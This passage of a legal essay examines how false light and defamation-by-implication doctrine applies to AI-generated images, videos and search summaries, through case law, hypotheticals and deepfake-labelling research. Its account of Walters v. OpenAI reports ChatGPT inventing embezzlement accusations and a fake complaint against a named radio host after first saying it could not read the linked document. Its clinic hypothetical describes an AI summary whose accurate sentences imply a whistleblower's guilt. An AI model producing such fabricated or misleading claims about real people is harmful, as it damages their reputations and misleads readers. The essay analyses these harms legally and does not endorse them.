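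The appeals court agreed that the jury should see the whole issue of *Chic*, to read it as an ordinary reader would. Halliwell points out that earlier decisions had taken their context from an article, a chapter or part of a broadcast. The court upheld liability but overturned the $95,000 award because the jury had compensated Braun twice for the same distress. She could retry the damages or keep only the $65,000 for invasion of privacy. Her false light claim would fail in Texas today because the state's highest court has since rejected the tort, though by only five votes to four, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Texas high court refuses to recognize claim for false light* (1994) reported.

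It is hard to say exactly what *Chic*'s readers believed about Braun, but they most likely thought she had chosen to appear in the magazine. The same idea explains *Douglass v. Hustler Magazine Inc* (OpenJurist), a 1985 appeal in which an actress complained that *Hustler* had published nude photographs from her sessions for *Playboy*. It also explains why a man named Brewer lost after *Hustler* reproduced a postcard he had made, which showed him apparently shooting himself in the head. He had contracted to sell the postcard commercially, so in the Ninth Circuit's view he had no right to choose where it appeared. A disreputable setting isn't enough without a false belief about the person.

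Solano's case has the most specific false impression of these cases. *Playgirl*'s January 1999 cover led readers to believe that the *Baywatch* actor appeared nude in the magazine, which anyone could check was false. The cover showed him in his red lifeguard trunks, under a headline promising sexy young television stars "exposed". Another headline, about "12 Sizzling Centerfolds", ran into his shoulder. Inside, he was fully dressed in a quarter-page profile about trying to be a good role model, for which he had neither posed nor given an interview.

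*Playgirl* replied that a reader who opened the magazine would learn the truth. The court noted that the profile was 21 pages from the cover and that shops sold the magazine sealed in plastic. It relied on an earlier case about a tabloid headline on O. J. Simpson's houseguest, "COPS THINK KATO DID IT". The article, seventeen pages in, explained that police suspected him of perjury, but the court in that case held that a jury could find that the front page accused him of murder. To show that *Playgirl* had conveyed the false message, Solano offered evidence that a vice president told staff to "sex up" the magazine and imply more nudity than it contained. The court sent Solano's case to a jury.

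### True sentences in a misleading order

In all of those cases, somebody put a picture in a misleading context. Judges and critics are much less comfortable with claims based only on accurate text, and the case they return to is Joe Anderson's suit against Gannett, owner of the *Pensacola News Journal*. According to Chance and Locke, the newspaper described his wife's death, then reported that he had filed for divorce days before the shooting, and only then said that the shooting had been found to be an accident. Anderson admitted that every fact was correct but said the order made him look like a murderer. The $18 million award was based on his claim that the story had cost his paving company a $50 million road contract.

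The two higher courts relied on the time limit and on Florida's refusal to recognize the tort. Neither decided whether a newspaper can be liable for the order in which it presents admitted facts, so the reversal doesn't quite prove that true reporting is safe, though people sometimes cite it that way. The size of the award also suggests that this was an ordinary claim for damage to reputation that had missed the libel deadline.

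Chance and Locke concede that the law should protect innocent people whose stock photographs end up beside ugly stories, because an editor who picks such a photograph usually has time to foresee the complaint. They think arranging accurate sentences is different, because a reporter on deadline faces the unpredictability that worried the Colorado justices. This is a good argument for newspapers, but it applies less well to a company that answers millions of questions with software. Such a company has no newsroom deadline and could check each answer about a named person for accusations that its sources don't support.

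Outside false light, courts have long accepted that accurate sentences can defame. In Memphis Publishing v. Nichols (1978), a newspaper accurately reported that a woman had gone to the Nichols home, found her own husband there with Mrs Nichols, and shot Mrs Nichols. The article left out that Mr Nichols and two neighbours were also in the room. The Tennessee Supreme Court held that literal truth was no defence if the article as a whole conveyed a false and defamatory meaning, in this case that Mrs Nichols was having an affair. This is defamation by implication, the claim that Florida kept.

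The doctrine is risky because a determined reader can find an insinuation in almost anything. The D.C. Circuit (2021) rejected a woman's claim that a Fox News executive had implied she was inventing sexual assault allegations against Roger Ailes. It repeated an older warning that courts should not let a plaintiff manufacture a meaning the words can't reasonably carry. A plaintiff who can find a false statement is nearly always better off alleging it. In *Castillo v. National Academy of Sciences* (2026), the same court rejected a claim of defamation by implication over statements about Castillo's ouster from the Academy, but revived his ordinary defamation and false light claims because he had alleged a false statement.

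### Whether the speaker stood behind the implication

To control the danger, several courts have added a requirement that ordinary defamation doesn't have. Robert White, a Washington police officer, sued over statements about drug tests he had taken. In *White v. Fraternal Order of Police* (1990), the D.C. Circuit held that reporting true facts isn't actionable merely because readers can reasonably draw a damaging inference from them. The manner or language of the report must also suggest that the speaker intends or endorses the inference. White's claim against the police officers' association survived, but his claims against a newspaper and a television network failed. Schwartz notes that the judges decided the false light claims the same way.

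Three years later, Chapin v. Knight-Ridder concerned newspaper coverage of a charity that sent gift packs to soldiers. The federal appeals court covering Virginia and neighbouring states required an "especially rigorous showing" from a plaintiff who complains about literally true facts, including language that affirmatively suggests the author endorses the false implication. *Economist did not implicitly defame railway company*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, reports that a District of Columbia court quoted those words in rejecting a railway company's claim that a columnist had implied it broke labour law. The columnist had never mentioned the law in question and had included facts in the company's favour.

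Layout can help show that a speaker endorses an implication. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, quotes a decision in favour of Fells, a former employee of the union SEIU. The union never expressly said that it had dismissed him for sexual misconduct, but the court still allowed his claim to proceed. It listed "suggestive" juxtaposition among the evidence of such endorsement.

Courts differ on whether a plaintiff must prove that the defendant intended the implication. In *White*, the judges said that whether the author intended or endorsed the inference was immaterial in deciding what a statement means. The plaintiff need only show that the communication appears to intend or endorse it. *Chapin* similarly requires the language itself to suggest this. Other courts require proof of actual intent. In *Dodds v. ABC* (1998), a judge complained that a television report about his crystal ball implied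 that he used it to decide cases, and the Ninth Circuit required him, as a public figure, to prove that the network intended to convey that impression. According to Virginia Defamation Lawyer, every Virginia plaintiff who relies on an implication has had to prove that the defendant meant to communicate it since the state's highest court decided *Pendleton v. Newsome*. *Solano*, decided four years after *Dodds*, seems to require less, since it would be enough that *Playgirl* recklessly disregarded how the average reader would interpret its words.

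A report of a rumour, such as "People say he is a convict", can be true and still lead readers to believe something false. Monica Dias described a *New York Times* reporter's successful appeal against a $480,000 false light award over an article that reported a rumour about a business executive. The existence of the rumour was not in doubt, so the appeal depended on what the reporter had known or meant.

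Section 9 of the draft Third Restatement covers defamation by implication. The Second Restatement has no such section, so courts had to build the doctrine from section 563 and the general rule that truth is a defence. Because section 9 covers defamation, a false light plaintiff can only ask a judge to apply it by analogy. Judges have usually been willing to apply defamation rules to false light claims in this way.

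### When a model arranged the words

All of these tests rest on the assumption that a person arranged the words. When an editor places a divorce petition beside a shooting, a jury can reasonably infer that the editor wanted readers to connect them, because editors choose their layouts. That inference fails for a generative model, which may put two facts side by side because similar facts often appeared together in its training material, or because a random draw favoured one sentence over another. The juxtaposition looks just as suggestive, but it isn't evidence of anyone's purpose.

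If a court requires actual intent, as in *Dodds* or Virginia, a company whose model produces a misleading summary will almost always escape liability, because no employee knew that the summary existed. A newspaper could then be liable for an arrangement that an editor considered carefully, while a company whose search tool produced the identical text thousands of times a day could not. Critics of false light might accept that result, since they distrust liability for true sentences anyway, but it would be strange to anyone who thinks the injury is what readers came to believe.

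Under a literal reading of *White*, the only question is whether the text looks as if its author endorses the inference, so it doesn't matter that the author was a machine. A court could examine the answer exactly as it would a newspaper paragraph. But *White*'s judges were trying to protect speakers who report facts and leave readers to draw their own conclusions, and a purely objective test would make companies answerable for accidents of word order. This may be why the fault requirement, a later and separate step in the claim, matters so much in AI cases. A court can let the text satisfy the implication test and then deal with accidents by asking what the company knew.

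Sometimes a human purpose is easy to find. A user may ask for a paragraph about the doctor that "sticks to the facts but makes it obvious he was in on it", and then publish the result. The user has endorsed the implication in writing, and the prompt would be better evidence than anything Solano's lawyers had. Even without such a prompt, the choice to publish can show purpose. Curtis bought the photograph of the girl in Birmingham and chose where to put it, though it hadn't taken the picture and didn't know her. A person who looks over an AI image, likes what it suggests and publishes it is in much the same position, even if the model added the most damaging detail without being asked.

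### Whether posting a realistic image states a fact

The photograph cases began with real events. The Gills did embrace, and a bystander did lift the girl to her feet, so any falsehood had to come from the words around the picture. With an AI image, the event itself may be invented. A plaintiff's lawyer can therefore argue that the problem of a misleading depiction with no false statement hardly arises. People take a realistic photograph as a record of something that happened, so anyone who publishes an image in that form, with no sign that it is synthetic, is telling viewers that the scene took place. If it didn't, the image itself is a false statement of fact.

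Much of this is sound. It also meets the requirement in section 652E's first comment that the matter published about the plaintiff be untrue, because the picture is then the untrue matter. Harrison lost because the film recorded a real seizure. If the station had generated the film and police had never touched him, the same accurate commentary would not have protected the station. A case about the actor Dustin Hoffman, whom *Los Angeles Magazine* showed by computer in a designer dress he had never worn, offers some support. The trial judge found that the magazine knew the image was false and intended readers to believe it, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Court protects magazine's spoof photo spread*. The Ninth Circuit reversed because the magazine had told readers in several places that it had altered the images digitally. Neither court seems to have thought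 that misleading readers required a false sentence.

The argument goes too far if it treats every synthetic image as false. Suppose the neighbour had generated a picture of the teacher sitting across a desk from a police officer. The desk, the officer's face and the coat on the chair would all be invented, but viewers would believe that police had questioned her, which is true. Under *Masson* the picture would be substantially accurate. The image has to lead people to believe something false, and invented details alone don't show that it does.

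A picture is also less definite than a sentence. An image of a woman in handcuffs might mean that police arrested her, or it might only illustrate a story about crime, as drawings and stock photographs do. The caption and setting usually settle which. Labels and people's growing suspicion of images affect whether viewers take the scene as real. Someone must also be claiming that the scene happened. An AI tool makes no such claim when it returns a picture to the user who asked for it, because the user knows where the picture came from. Any such claim comes from whoever posts the picture.

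Within those limits, the argument treats most unlabelled realistic fakes as ordinary falsehoods rather than as depictions that state no false fact. This helps plaintiffs a good deal. The Minnesotan teacher, whose false light claim would fail, could plead defamation based on the image itself. In a court that follows *White* or *Chapin*, she could argue that the extra showing shouldn't apply because she isn't complaining about literally true facts. The argument doesn't help with text in which every sentence is accurate.

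### The handcuffs image

The teacher's lawyer should choose carefully among several sentences that might describe what viewers believe after seeing the neighbour's post. "She is a criminal" claims too much, because reasonable people know that police arrest innocent people. "Police suspected her of something" is plausible but hard to disprove, because the neighbour could find an officer who had briefly wondered about her. "Police handcuffed her" is the most literal and the easiest to disprove. "Police arrested her" is almost as easy to disprove, and it comes closest to the belief that hurts her.

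Whether a reasonable viewer would believe the false impression is probably a jury question, as it was in *Solano*, and a strong one for the teacher. The neighbour will argue that the caption mentions only questioning and that nobody should read more into it. But the caption and the picture support each other. A viewer who wondered whether the image was genuine would find beneath it a plain factual statement about the police, including the day of the week. In that respect, the neighbour would have been better off with no caption.

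The difference between a witness and a person under arrest is plainly material. The picture also supplies the extra element that *White* requires to show that the neighbour conveyed the falsehood, since someone who wanted only to report the questioning did not need to show handcuffs. The neighbour might say that the prompt asked for "my neighbour talking to the police" and that the model added the handcuffs. That could matter later, when the question is what the neighbour knew, but it is a weak answer here because the neighbour saw the handcuffs before posting.

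### The clinic summary

The doctor's case is harder, and it depends on details of wording. The misleading version might read, "A complaint from a member of staff led investigators to the clinic. The clinic had billed insurers for treatments that no patient received. The doctor worked there for six years and left shortly before two colleagues pleaded guilty. Investigators interviewed him twice." Every sentence is accurate, but the doctor was the member of staff who complained. Because the summary introduces him only after describing the fraud, a reader will assume that someone else made the complaint.

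The proposition is that the doctor took part in the fraud. It is false and close to the reverse of the truth, so materiality is easy to show. It is less certain that a reasonable reader would believe it. The company can argue that the summary never accuses him and that interviews and resignations are common in any investigation. The doctor can argue that a reader who asks about one man expects the answer to be about him, and so reads each fact as bearing on his guilt. On the wording above, the doctor has the stronger argument, though a judge who takes the warning against manufactured meanings seriously might disagree.

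The company will also point to the sources linked beneath the answer, any one of which might clear him. The cover cases suggest that this won't always work. Kaelin's accurate article was seventeen pages from the headline, and a jury could find that too far. A link takes only one click, but many people ask a search tool for a summary so they don't have to read the pages behind it. The fair versions that 2,850 other people got don't help the company either, because section 563 concerns what a recipient reasonably understood from the communication that recipient received.

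The remaining question is whether the company conveyed the accusation. Under an objective reading of *White*, the doctor can argue that putting the guilty pleas beside his departure suggests endorsement. The company will reply that the summary reports true facts in a neutral tone, which *White* protects. Under *Dodds*, if a court treated him as a public figure, or under a rule like Virginia's, the claim would probably fail at this step, because nobody at the company meant to say anything about him. Courts have not yet settled which approach suits machine-generated text, and his prospects depend more on that choice than on anything in the summary.

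He also needs the exact words readers saw, because the tool's phrasing changes from one answer to the next and a court can't judge the order of sentences that nobody saved. A screenshot from one of the 150 readers, or the company's logs, would be the most important exhibit in his case.

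## Whether viewers take the depiction as real: labels, satire and fiction

Viewers of the neighbour's post had no reason to think the handcuffs were invented. If the neighbour had written "Parody, this never happened" across the picture, the teacher would have a much weaker claim, because a depiction creates a false impression only if a reasonable viewer could believe it. The swimsuit image and the embrace video both carry labels, so claims over them are the most likely to fail at this step.

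Evidence that one viewer mistook a depiction for reality doesn't settle whether a reasonable viewer would. Most of the law on that question comes from defamation cases.

### Satire

In 1983 *Hustler* magazine printed a mock liqueur advertisement in which Jerry Falwell, a nationally known minister, appeared to recall a first sexual experience with his mother in an outhouse. The page carried a notice calling it an "ad parody not to be taken seriously", according to *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell*, a case summary by the free-speech group FIRE. Falwell sued for libel, invasion of privacy and intentional infliction of emotional distress. The trial judge rejected the privacy claim before it reached the jury. The jurors rejected the libel claim because nobody could reasonably understand the parody as describing actual facts about him, but still awarded him damages for distress.

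In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed Jerry Falwell's award for emotional distress over a parody ad. It held that a state's interest in sparing public figures distress can't justify liability for speech that "could not reasonably have been interpreted as stating actual facts" about them. The Court didn't rule on false light, since the privacy claim had ended at trial. But false light also compensates distress, and the decision would mean little if a public figure could recover for the same parody by calling the claim false light.

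The wording of the jury's libel finding matches the test in *Pring v. Penthouse* (1982). *Penthouse* had published a short story about a baton-twirling Miss Wyoming whose skill at oral sex makes men levitate. Kimerli Pring, a real Miss Wyoming who twirled a baton, sued, and a jury awarded her more than $26 million. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the verdict because no reader could take physically impossible events as facts about her. One judge dissented, pointing out that levitation is impossible but oral sex is not. The dissent identifies a real risk that readers of satire may dismiss the absurd part of a story and still believe the plausible part.

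The Texas Supreme Court considered unlabeled satire in *New Times v. Isaacks* (2004). After a Texas judge sent a thirteen-year-old boy to juvenile detention over a violent Halloween story he had written for school, the *Dallas Observer* ran an invented report that the same judge had jailed a six-year-old girl for her book report on *Where the Wild Things Are*. The newspaper made up quotations for the judge and for the district attorney, Bruce Isaacks. Some readers believed the report, and both officials sued for libel and lost. Those readers' mistakes didn't decide the case, because the court asked how a person of ordinary intelligence would understand the whole article, including clues such as a religious group with the initials GOOF.

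An AI video usually offers fewer clues that it isn't real than a written parody does. Two politicians embracing is physically possible, and a short clip has no narrator whose remarks become steadily sillier. The test is the same, but a satirist who uses realistic video lacks much of the evidence that protected *Penthouse* and the *Observer*, so a label matters more.

### Realistic fiction

Drama raises a different problem, because writers use real details to make invented ones convincing. Netflix's series *The Queen's Gambit* follows Beth Harmon, a fictional American chess player. In the last episode, a commentator at an invented 1968 tournament mentions the real Georgian champion Nona Gaprindashvili and says she "has never faced men", while an actor resembling her sits in the audience. According to her complaint, she had by then played at least 59 men, including at least ten grandmasters.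 The novel on which the series is based correctly says that she had played men.

In the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss and Denying Motion to Strike* (2022), Judge Virginia Phillips rejected Netflix's argument that no reasonable viewer would take a line in a fictional series as fact. A commentator in the series used a real person's name and referred to her real career, and the setting was historical, so viewers could reasonably take the line as one of the show's accurate details. Phillips treated the notice that the series was fiction as only one factor.

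She distinguished two cases that defendants had won. In one, the law firm Mossack Fonseca complained about its portrayal in a Netflix film whose plot viewers would recognise as dramatised. In the other, the actress Olivia de Havilland sued over a drama's invented interviews, which viewers would not have taken for her literal words. The distinction seems to be that audiences know the main story is made up but assume someone checked the passing details.

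Judge Phillips let the defamation claim proceed but dismissed Gaprindashvili's false light claim with prejudice, so she couldn't refile it. The judge reasoned that false light in California protects private life, while the line concerned only the plaintiff's public career, and that defamation offered a complete remedy. The private-life requirement is stricter than the Restatement, whose examples include a poet's published work, but it is a serious obstacle for a senator. Netflix gave notice of an appeal, according to Vanderbilt University's *Checkmate*, and the parties settled later in 2022.

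### Walters v. OpenAI

AI companies warn users that answers may be wrong, but they rarely describe their tools as writing fiction. *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia trial court decision, is the leading American ruling on the legal effect of such warnings.

On 3 May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edits a gun-rights website, wanted a summary of a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation had just filed against Washington state's attorney general. He sat on the foundation's board and already had a press release about the suit and a copy of the complaint. He pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary, then started a new conversation and supplied only a link.

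OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes the exchange. ChatGPT first replied that it had no internet access and couldn't read documents. Riehl entered the link again, and ChatGPT produced a summary in which an unnamed treasurer of the foundation was accused of embezzlement. When he tried once more, it named the treasurer as Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host whom Riehl had known for more than ten years.

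Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer, and nobody had accused him of anything. *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025) lists the invented allegations, which included spending the foundation's money on himself and manipulating bank statements. ChatGPT also generated the text of a complaint in a case that didn't exist. Riehl was suspicious at once. He searched for news reports and found none, discovered that the case number belonged to an unrelated suit, and phoned the foundation's head, who confirmed that the story was false. He worked this out within about ninety minutes and published nothing. The next day, he and Walters couldn't reproduce the error with the same prompts.

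Throughout the exchange, a line under the text box warned that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Riehl had also accepted terms of use with a similar warning, and he had seen the program invent things before.

Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, and Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) sets out her reasons in detail. One was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position couldn't have taken the output as stating actual facts. She relied on the general warnings, on ChatGPT's statements that it couldn't open the link and had no information after September 2021, and on Riehl's own disbelief. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* notes that her standard gave the reader "time for reflection", so the ninety minutes of checking counted in OpenAI's favour.

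Walters argued that it was negligent to release a program known to make things up, but he offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the judge's answer that his argument would make a developer liable for every error, however much care it took. She also treated Walters as a public figure on this subject, which required him to prove actual malice, and nobody at OpenAI had known about the answer. Walters conceded that he had suffered no damages. He could not recover punitive damages either, because Georgia law requires a plaintiff to ask for a retraction first and he never did.

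The ruling on meaning is narrower than its reputation, because few readers have the true document in front of them and know the accused man personally, as the reader in this case did. Goldman, a law professor, thinks the case was so weak that it teaches little, but that lawsuits of this kind are finished if disclaimers alone are enough to defeat them. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) welcomes the result because it gives companies a reason to warn users and journalists a reason to check. That is a reasonable argument about incentives, but the person in the false story sees no warning and has no chance to check the answer before somebody acts on it.

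### Whether a warning of possible error is enough

Two years before the ruling, the law professor Eugene Volokh argued in *Large Libel Models* that such warnings shouldn't prevent liability. A newspaper can't accuse a named man of abusing children and escape a libel suit by adding that the report might be inaccurate. Someone who repeats a rumour is liable even if they call it a rumour, and under the Restatement even if they say they don't believe it. Volokh accepts that a label may work if it describes the content as fiction or parody, because then nobody is asserting anything. AI companies don't label their chatbots that way because they market them as reliable.

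Walters's lawyer made the same point by comparing OpenAI to "the neighborhood gossip" who passes on stories while saying they may not be true. The comparison is useful for showing how people understand such statements, because many people believe gossip, but it is weaker on fault because a gossip knows which story he is repeating.

Both positions can be right about different readers. Riehl was a wary reader with good information. The typical reader in Volokh's *The First Stab Theory* is a patient who looks up a doctor, sees a fabricated quotation about malpractice and chooses somebody else. The patient loses nothing by being wrong, so has no reason to check. In *Communications Can Be Defamatory Even If Readers Realize There's a Considerable Risk*, Volokh also quotes OpenAI's warning, in its technical report on GPT-4, that fabrications "can become more dangerous as models become more truthful"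 because users come to trust them. Tedone (2026), a lawyer writing a year after the Georgia decision, doubts in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations* that courts will keep giving disclaimers the same weight.

A Munich court took a contrary view of disclaimers in a 2026 ruling on AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results. An American lawyer can use the ruling only as a contrast, because in Germany a person can usually get a court order against a false statement without proving fault.

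A warning about mistakes also doesn't address a false impression created by the order of true facts, as in the clinic summary. Suppose the search tool displays "AI answers may contain mistakes" beneath the misleading version. A reader who, prompted by the warning, checks each sentence about the doctor will find them all accurate, and may end up more convinced of his guilt.

### What an "AI-generated" label tells the viewer

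Labels on images have a similar gap, because "AI-generated" describes how a picture was made, not whether the event happened. News programmes used drawings and re-enactments of real events long before image generators existed. If the neighbour had added "AI-generated" beneath the picture of the teacher in handcuffs and left the caption about police questioning, some viewers would reasonably have concluded that the picture illustrated a real arrest. A label reading "This never happened" would address that belief directly.

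The label also has to reach people while they are forming the belief, as the magazine's notices in Dustin Hoffman's case did. A line at the end of a video, or in a description that most viewers never open, is more like the article seventeen pages behind the headline about O. J. Simpson's houseguest. Riehl reflected for ninety minutes, so his response doesn't show how someone would take a ten-second clip.

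### Experiments on labelled fakes

Even a clear label may not fully stop a deepfake from influencing viewers. The most direct evidence is *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, by Clark and Lewandowsky, two psychologists at the University of Bristol. They showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral transgression, warned some of them that it was fake, and then asked about the person's guilt. Many people who had read the warning still relied on the video, including some who said they believed the warning. The three experiments had 175, 275 and 223 participants, according to a summary of the same title by the AI consultancy OwnYourAI.

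The first two experiments used a fairly realistic one-minute clip, described in the supplement to Clark and Lewandowsky's preprint *Seeing is Believing*. In it, John Carter, a local politician, sits in a noisy bar with a glass of wine and talks quietly to somebody off camera. But Carter is fictional, so participants knew only what the experimenters supplied about him. Some may have based their answers on the video because they had no other information, which would not happen with a senator whom voters have watched for years.

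Other experiments measured effects on reputation and persuasion as well as belief. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes research in the United States and the Netherlands. Some participants read advice on spotting fabricated news before watching, and others saw a point-by-point fact-check afterwards. In both countries, people found the altered videos far less believable than genuine articles, probably because the politicians' remarks were so odd, yet the politicians' reputations still suffered. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* covers an experiment with written arguments about public policy. Although 92% of participants believed the label stating who or what had written the message, the label did not change how much the message persuaded them. An argument is no less sound because a machine wrote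 it, so this result is weak evidence about fake videos of real events.

### Whether a lingering influence is a false impression

The Bristol experiments come closest to measuring a false impression, because whether Carter committed an offence is a question of fact. In the American and Dutch research, viewers thought less of a politician after watching a video they largely disbelieved. That injury is real, but it probably falls outside the tort because it is hard to state as a claim that a witness could prove false.

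A plaintiff could still offer this kind of research as evidence. Judge Phillips said that viewers' reactions to *The Queen's Gambit* supported her reading, although they weren't decisive. In *Walters*, the judge gave real weight to the fact that the one actual reader did not believe the output. If a reader's disbelief helps the defendant, evidence that viewers still believe a depiction after being warned ought to help the plaintiff.

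Defendants have the stronger argument here when the label is clear. The reasonable viewer is a legal standard as well as a prediction of how people will react, and judges expect that viewer to accept a plain statement that an event never happened. The *Isaacks* court knew that some people had believed the story about the six-year-old and still ruled for the newspaper. If any measurable influence were enough for liability, no disclaimer could protect a parody, because parody is meant to change how people see its target. The research should matter more when the label is vague, late or easy to miss, where it can help a jury decide what viewers understood.

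### Political fakes and the election laws

Judges have been especially protective of political fakes. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her record. He described it as parody, but Elon Musk shared it on X without that description, and California's governor promised to outlaw such videos. The state enacted two statutes that September. One let people sue over deceptive election content and exempted satire only if its makers labelled it, in text at least as large as any other in the video. Kohls said that a label of that size would fill the screen.

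In October 2024 the federal judge John Mendez blocked nearly all of that statute in *Kohls v. Bonta*, and in August 2025 he struck it down under the First Amendment. He reasoned that the state could answer false political speech with more speech, and that the statute covered far more than harmful lies. That month he also struck down the companion statute, which required large platforms to remove such content, because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for other people's posts. His 2024 opinion noted that defamation and privacy torts already gave people a remedy for altered depictions. The ruling therefore protects political fakes from a broad statute but leaves room for the person depicted to sue for false light.

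Minnesota's law is narrower, covering only deepfakes so realistic that a reasonable person would believe them, which is close to the question in a false light case. When Kohls challenged that law too, a federal judge refused in January 2025 to suspend it. She found that he had no standing to sue because he labelled his videos as parody, so the law didn't threaten him. She didn't decide whether the law was constitutional. In practice, the California and Minnesota rulings both leave people free to publish labelled political satire, though for different reasons, and neither protects someone who passes off a realistic fake as genuine.

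### The swimsuit image

The chatbot labels the swimsuit image as AI-made, so a reasonable viewer knows that the woman didn't pose for it. Her lawyer has to identify some other false belief, such as that she agreed to the image. The label doesn't mention consent, and Jeannie Braun won partly because *Chic*'s readers would think she had chosen to appear in the magazine. But viewers of a public thread can usually see that another user asked for the picture. The argument is stronger if the thread hides the request.

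The image might also imply "This is what her body looks like." That is probably false, because the model invented whatever the original photograph didn't show. But a viewer who reads the label has been told this, and a court would struggle to say which details were materially wrong. The false light claim is weaker still if the image appears only in a private chat, because the only viewer is the person who asked for the change.

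So a claim over the labelled image will probably fail at this step, however humiliating the image is. The harm that labelled sexual images cause is relevant to offensiveness, but it doesn't show that viewers believed something false. If someone crops out the label and reposts the picture, new viewers would believe that she had posed, and she would have a straightforward false impression to prove against whoever reposted it.

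### The embrace video

The senator's claim faces more obstacles. If the satirist's label reads "AI satire", a reasonable viewer won't believe that the embrace took place. She could argue, following the dissent in *Pring*, that viewers will disbelieve the hug but still accept the suggestion that she is secretly friendly with her rival. But that suggestion is a comment on her politics, and a judge would probably treat it as opinion. The American and Dutch findings might help her show that the video reduced her support, but not that anyone believed it.

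If the only label is "AI-generated" in the corner, the claim becomes arguable. Politicians do reconcile with their opponents, and a viewer might take the clip as an illustration of a real reconciliation, particularly in a week when the two had just voted together. The satirist would then have to rely on the rest of the post, the account's reputation for jokes and the senator's well-known hostility to her rival. *Isaacks* helps the satirist because a reasonable reader notices clues, though a silent embrace contains few.

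If the video has no label or comic setting, viewers could reasonably believe it, and the senator would satisfy this step in most states that recognise the tort. She could still lose in California under the private-life rule that Judge Phillips applied to Gaprindashvili, because the senator's relations with a political rival are part of her public career.

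## Whether an AI output has been given publicity

Suppose the search tool had given the misleading version of the clinic summary to only one patient. The doctor could sue for defamation over that answer, but his false light claim would almost certainly fail because an answer to one person is not publicity. This would be true even if the patient firmly believed the doctor was a fraud. AI tools mostly answer people individually and in private, so the publicity requirement excludes many AI outputs that would otherwise qualify.

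### How many people are enough

The Restatement defines publicity in the first comment to section 652D, which covers the private-facts tort (publicising embarrassing truths about someone), and the same definition applies to false light under section 652E. Publicity depends on how widely a communication reaches, whatever the medium. A creditor gives an unpaid debt publicity by putting a notice about it in his shop window, but not by writing to the debtor's employer. A handbill that goes to a large number of people or a speech to a large audience is also enough.

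The drafters did not say how many people a communication must reach, and courts have mostly declined to set a number. The Colorado Supreme Court held in Robert C. Ozer, P.C. v. Borquez (1997) that no threshold exists and that each case depends on its facts. In Bodah v. Lakeville Motor Express (2003), a trucking company faxed the names and Social Security numbers of 204 employees to sixteen of its managers, and Minnesota's highest court held that this was not publicity. Both were private-facts cases. For false light, the Judicial Council of California cites Warfield v. Peninsula Golf & Country Club (1989), where a golf club had printed an account about the plaintiff in its membership newsletter. The court held that this was not a general public disclosure.

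The definition of publicity includes matter that is "substantially certain" to become public knowledge, so a plaintiff can argue about where a story was bound to spread as well as who had already heard it.

### Small groups that matter to the plaintiff

Some courts accept a much smaller audience if its members matter to the plaintiff. In Beaumont v. Brown (1977), officials at Michigan's labour department had written to military authorities about one of their employees, who said the letter exposed embarrassing private facts. The Michigan Supreme Court declined to define publicity by the number of people told. It reasoned that, for someone who isn't a public figure, the relevant public may be fellow employees, club members, a church, family or neighbours. An Illinois appeals court followed this reasoning in Miller v. Motorola (1990), where an employee alleged that her co-workers learned of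 her mastectomy after the company's nurse had promised to keep it confidential. The court held that disclosure to people with whom the plaintiff has a special relationship can satisfy the publicity requirement.

Both decisions arose under the private-facts tort, so a plaintiff has to persuade a court to apply them to false light. The obvious argument for doing so is that the two torts share one definition of publicity. Illinois courts accepted the extension in Poulos v. Lutheran Social Services (2000), a false light case. The argument against it is that a person whose true secrets reach a small group usually has no other claim, because truth defeats defamation, whereas the subject of a false story told to five colleagues can normally sue for defamation. Publicity is also one of the few requirements that keep false light from covering everything defamation covers, so relaxing it would strengthen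 the objection that led Texas and Florida to reject the tort.

That reply suits the doctor's case better than that of the woman in the swimsuit image. An accusation of fraud is defamatory whoever hears it, but an image that only humiliates her may not be, so a strict publicity rule could leave her with neither a defamation claim nor a false light claim.

States can reach sharply different answers on the same facts. The claim over the golf club's newsletter failed in California, although Michigan's list includes fellow club members. If a hospital's five-person hiring committee asked the search tool about the doctor and got the misleading version, he would have a reasonable argument for publicity in Illinois but hardly any in California.

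### An answer that only the user sees

Volokh argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *What "Publication" Means in Defamation Cases* that a chatbot's private reply is at least published, which some people dispute. Defamation law has always covered personal letters, telephone calls and notes on a former employee's job record, each of which may have one recipient. A chatbot's answer to anyone other than the plaintiff is published in the same way.

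Volokh accepts that false light requires more than communication to one person. Frederick Riehl was the only known reader of ChatGPT's story about Mark Walters, so Walters could not have won a false light claim over it even if Riehl had believed it.

### Separate answers to many users

The clinic summary is a harder case. Of the 3,000 people who asked, only the 150 (5 per cent) who got the misleading version can count as the audience for a false impression. A court has to decide whether those 150 answers together amount to publicity or are separate private messages.

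The doctor will say that one company's system gave 150 strangers the same false impression of one man. Volokh argues that a statement can have publicity when it reaches many people at different times, even if the wording varies somewhat. He points to the federal copyright statute, under which a company can perform a song publicly by transmitting it to people in separate places at separate times. A web page also reaches its readers one by one, and nobody doubts that a public page has publicity.

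The US Supreme Court applied that statute to a similar arrangement in American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo (2014). Aereo streamed television over the internet using a separate antenna and copy of the programme for each subscriber, and argued that every stream was therefore private. Six of the nine justices disagreed because Aereo was sending the same programme to many unrelated people. A search company that sends each customer a separate summary is in a comparable position.

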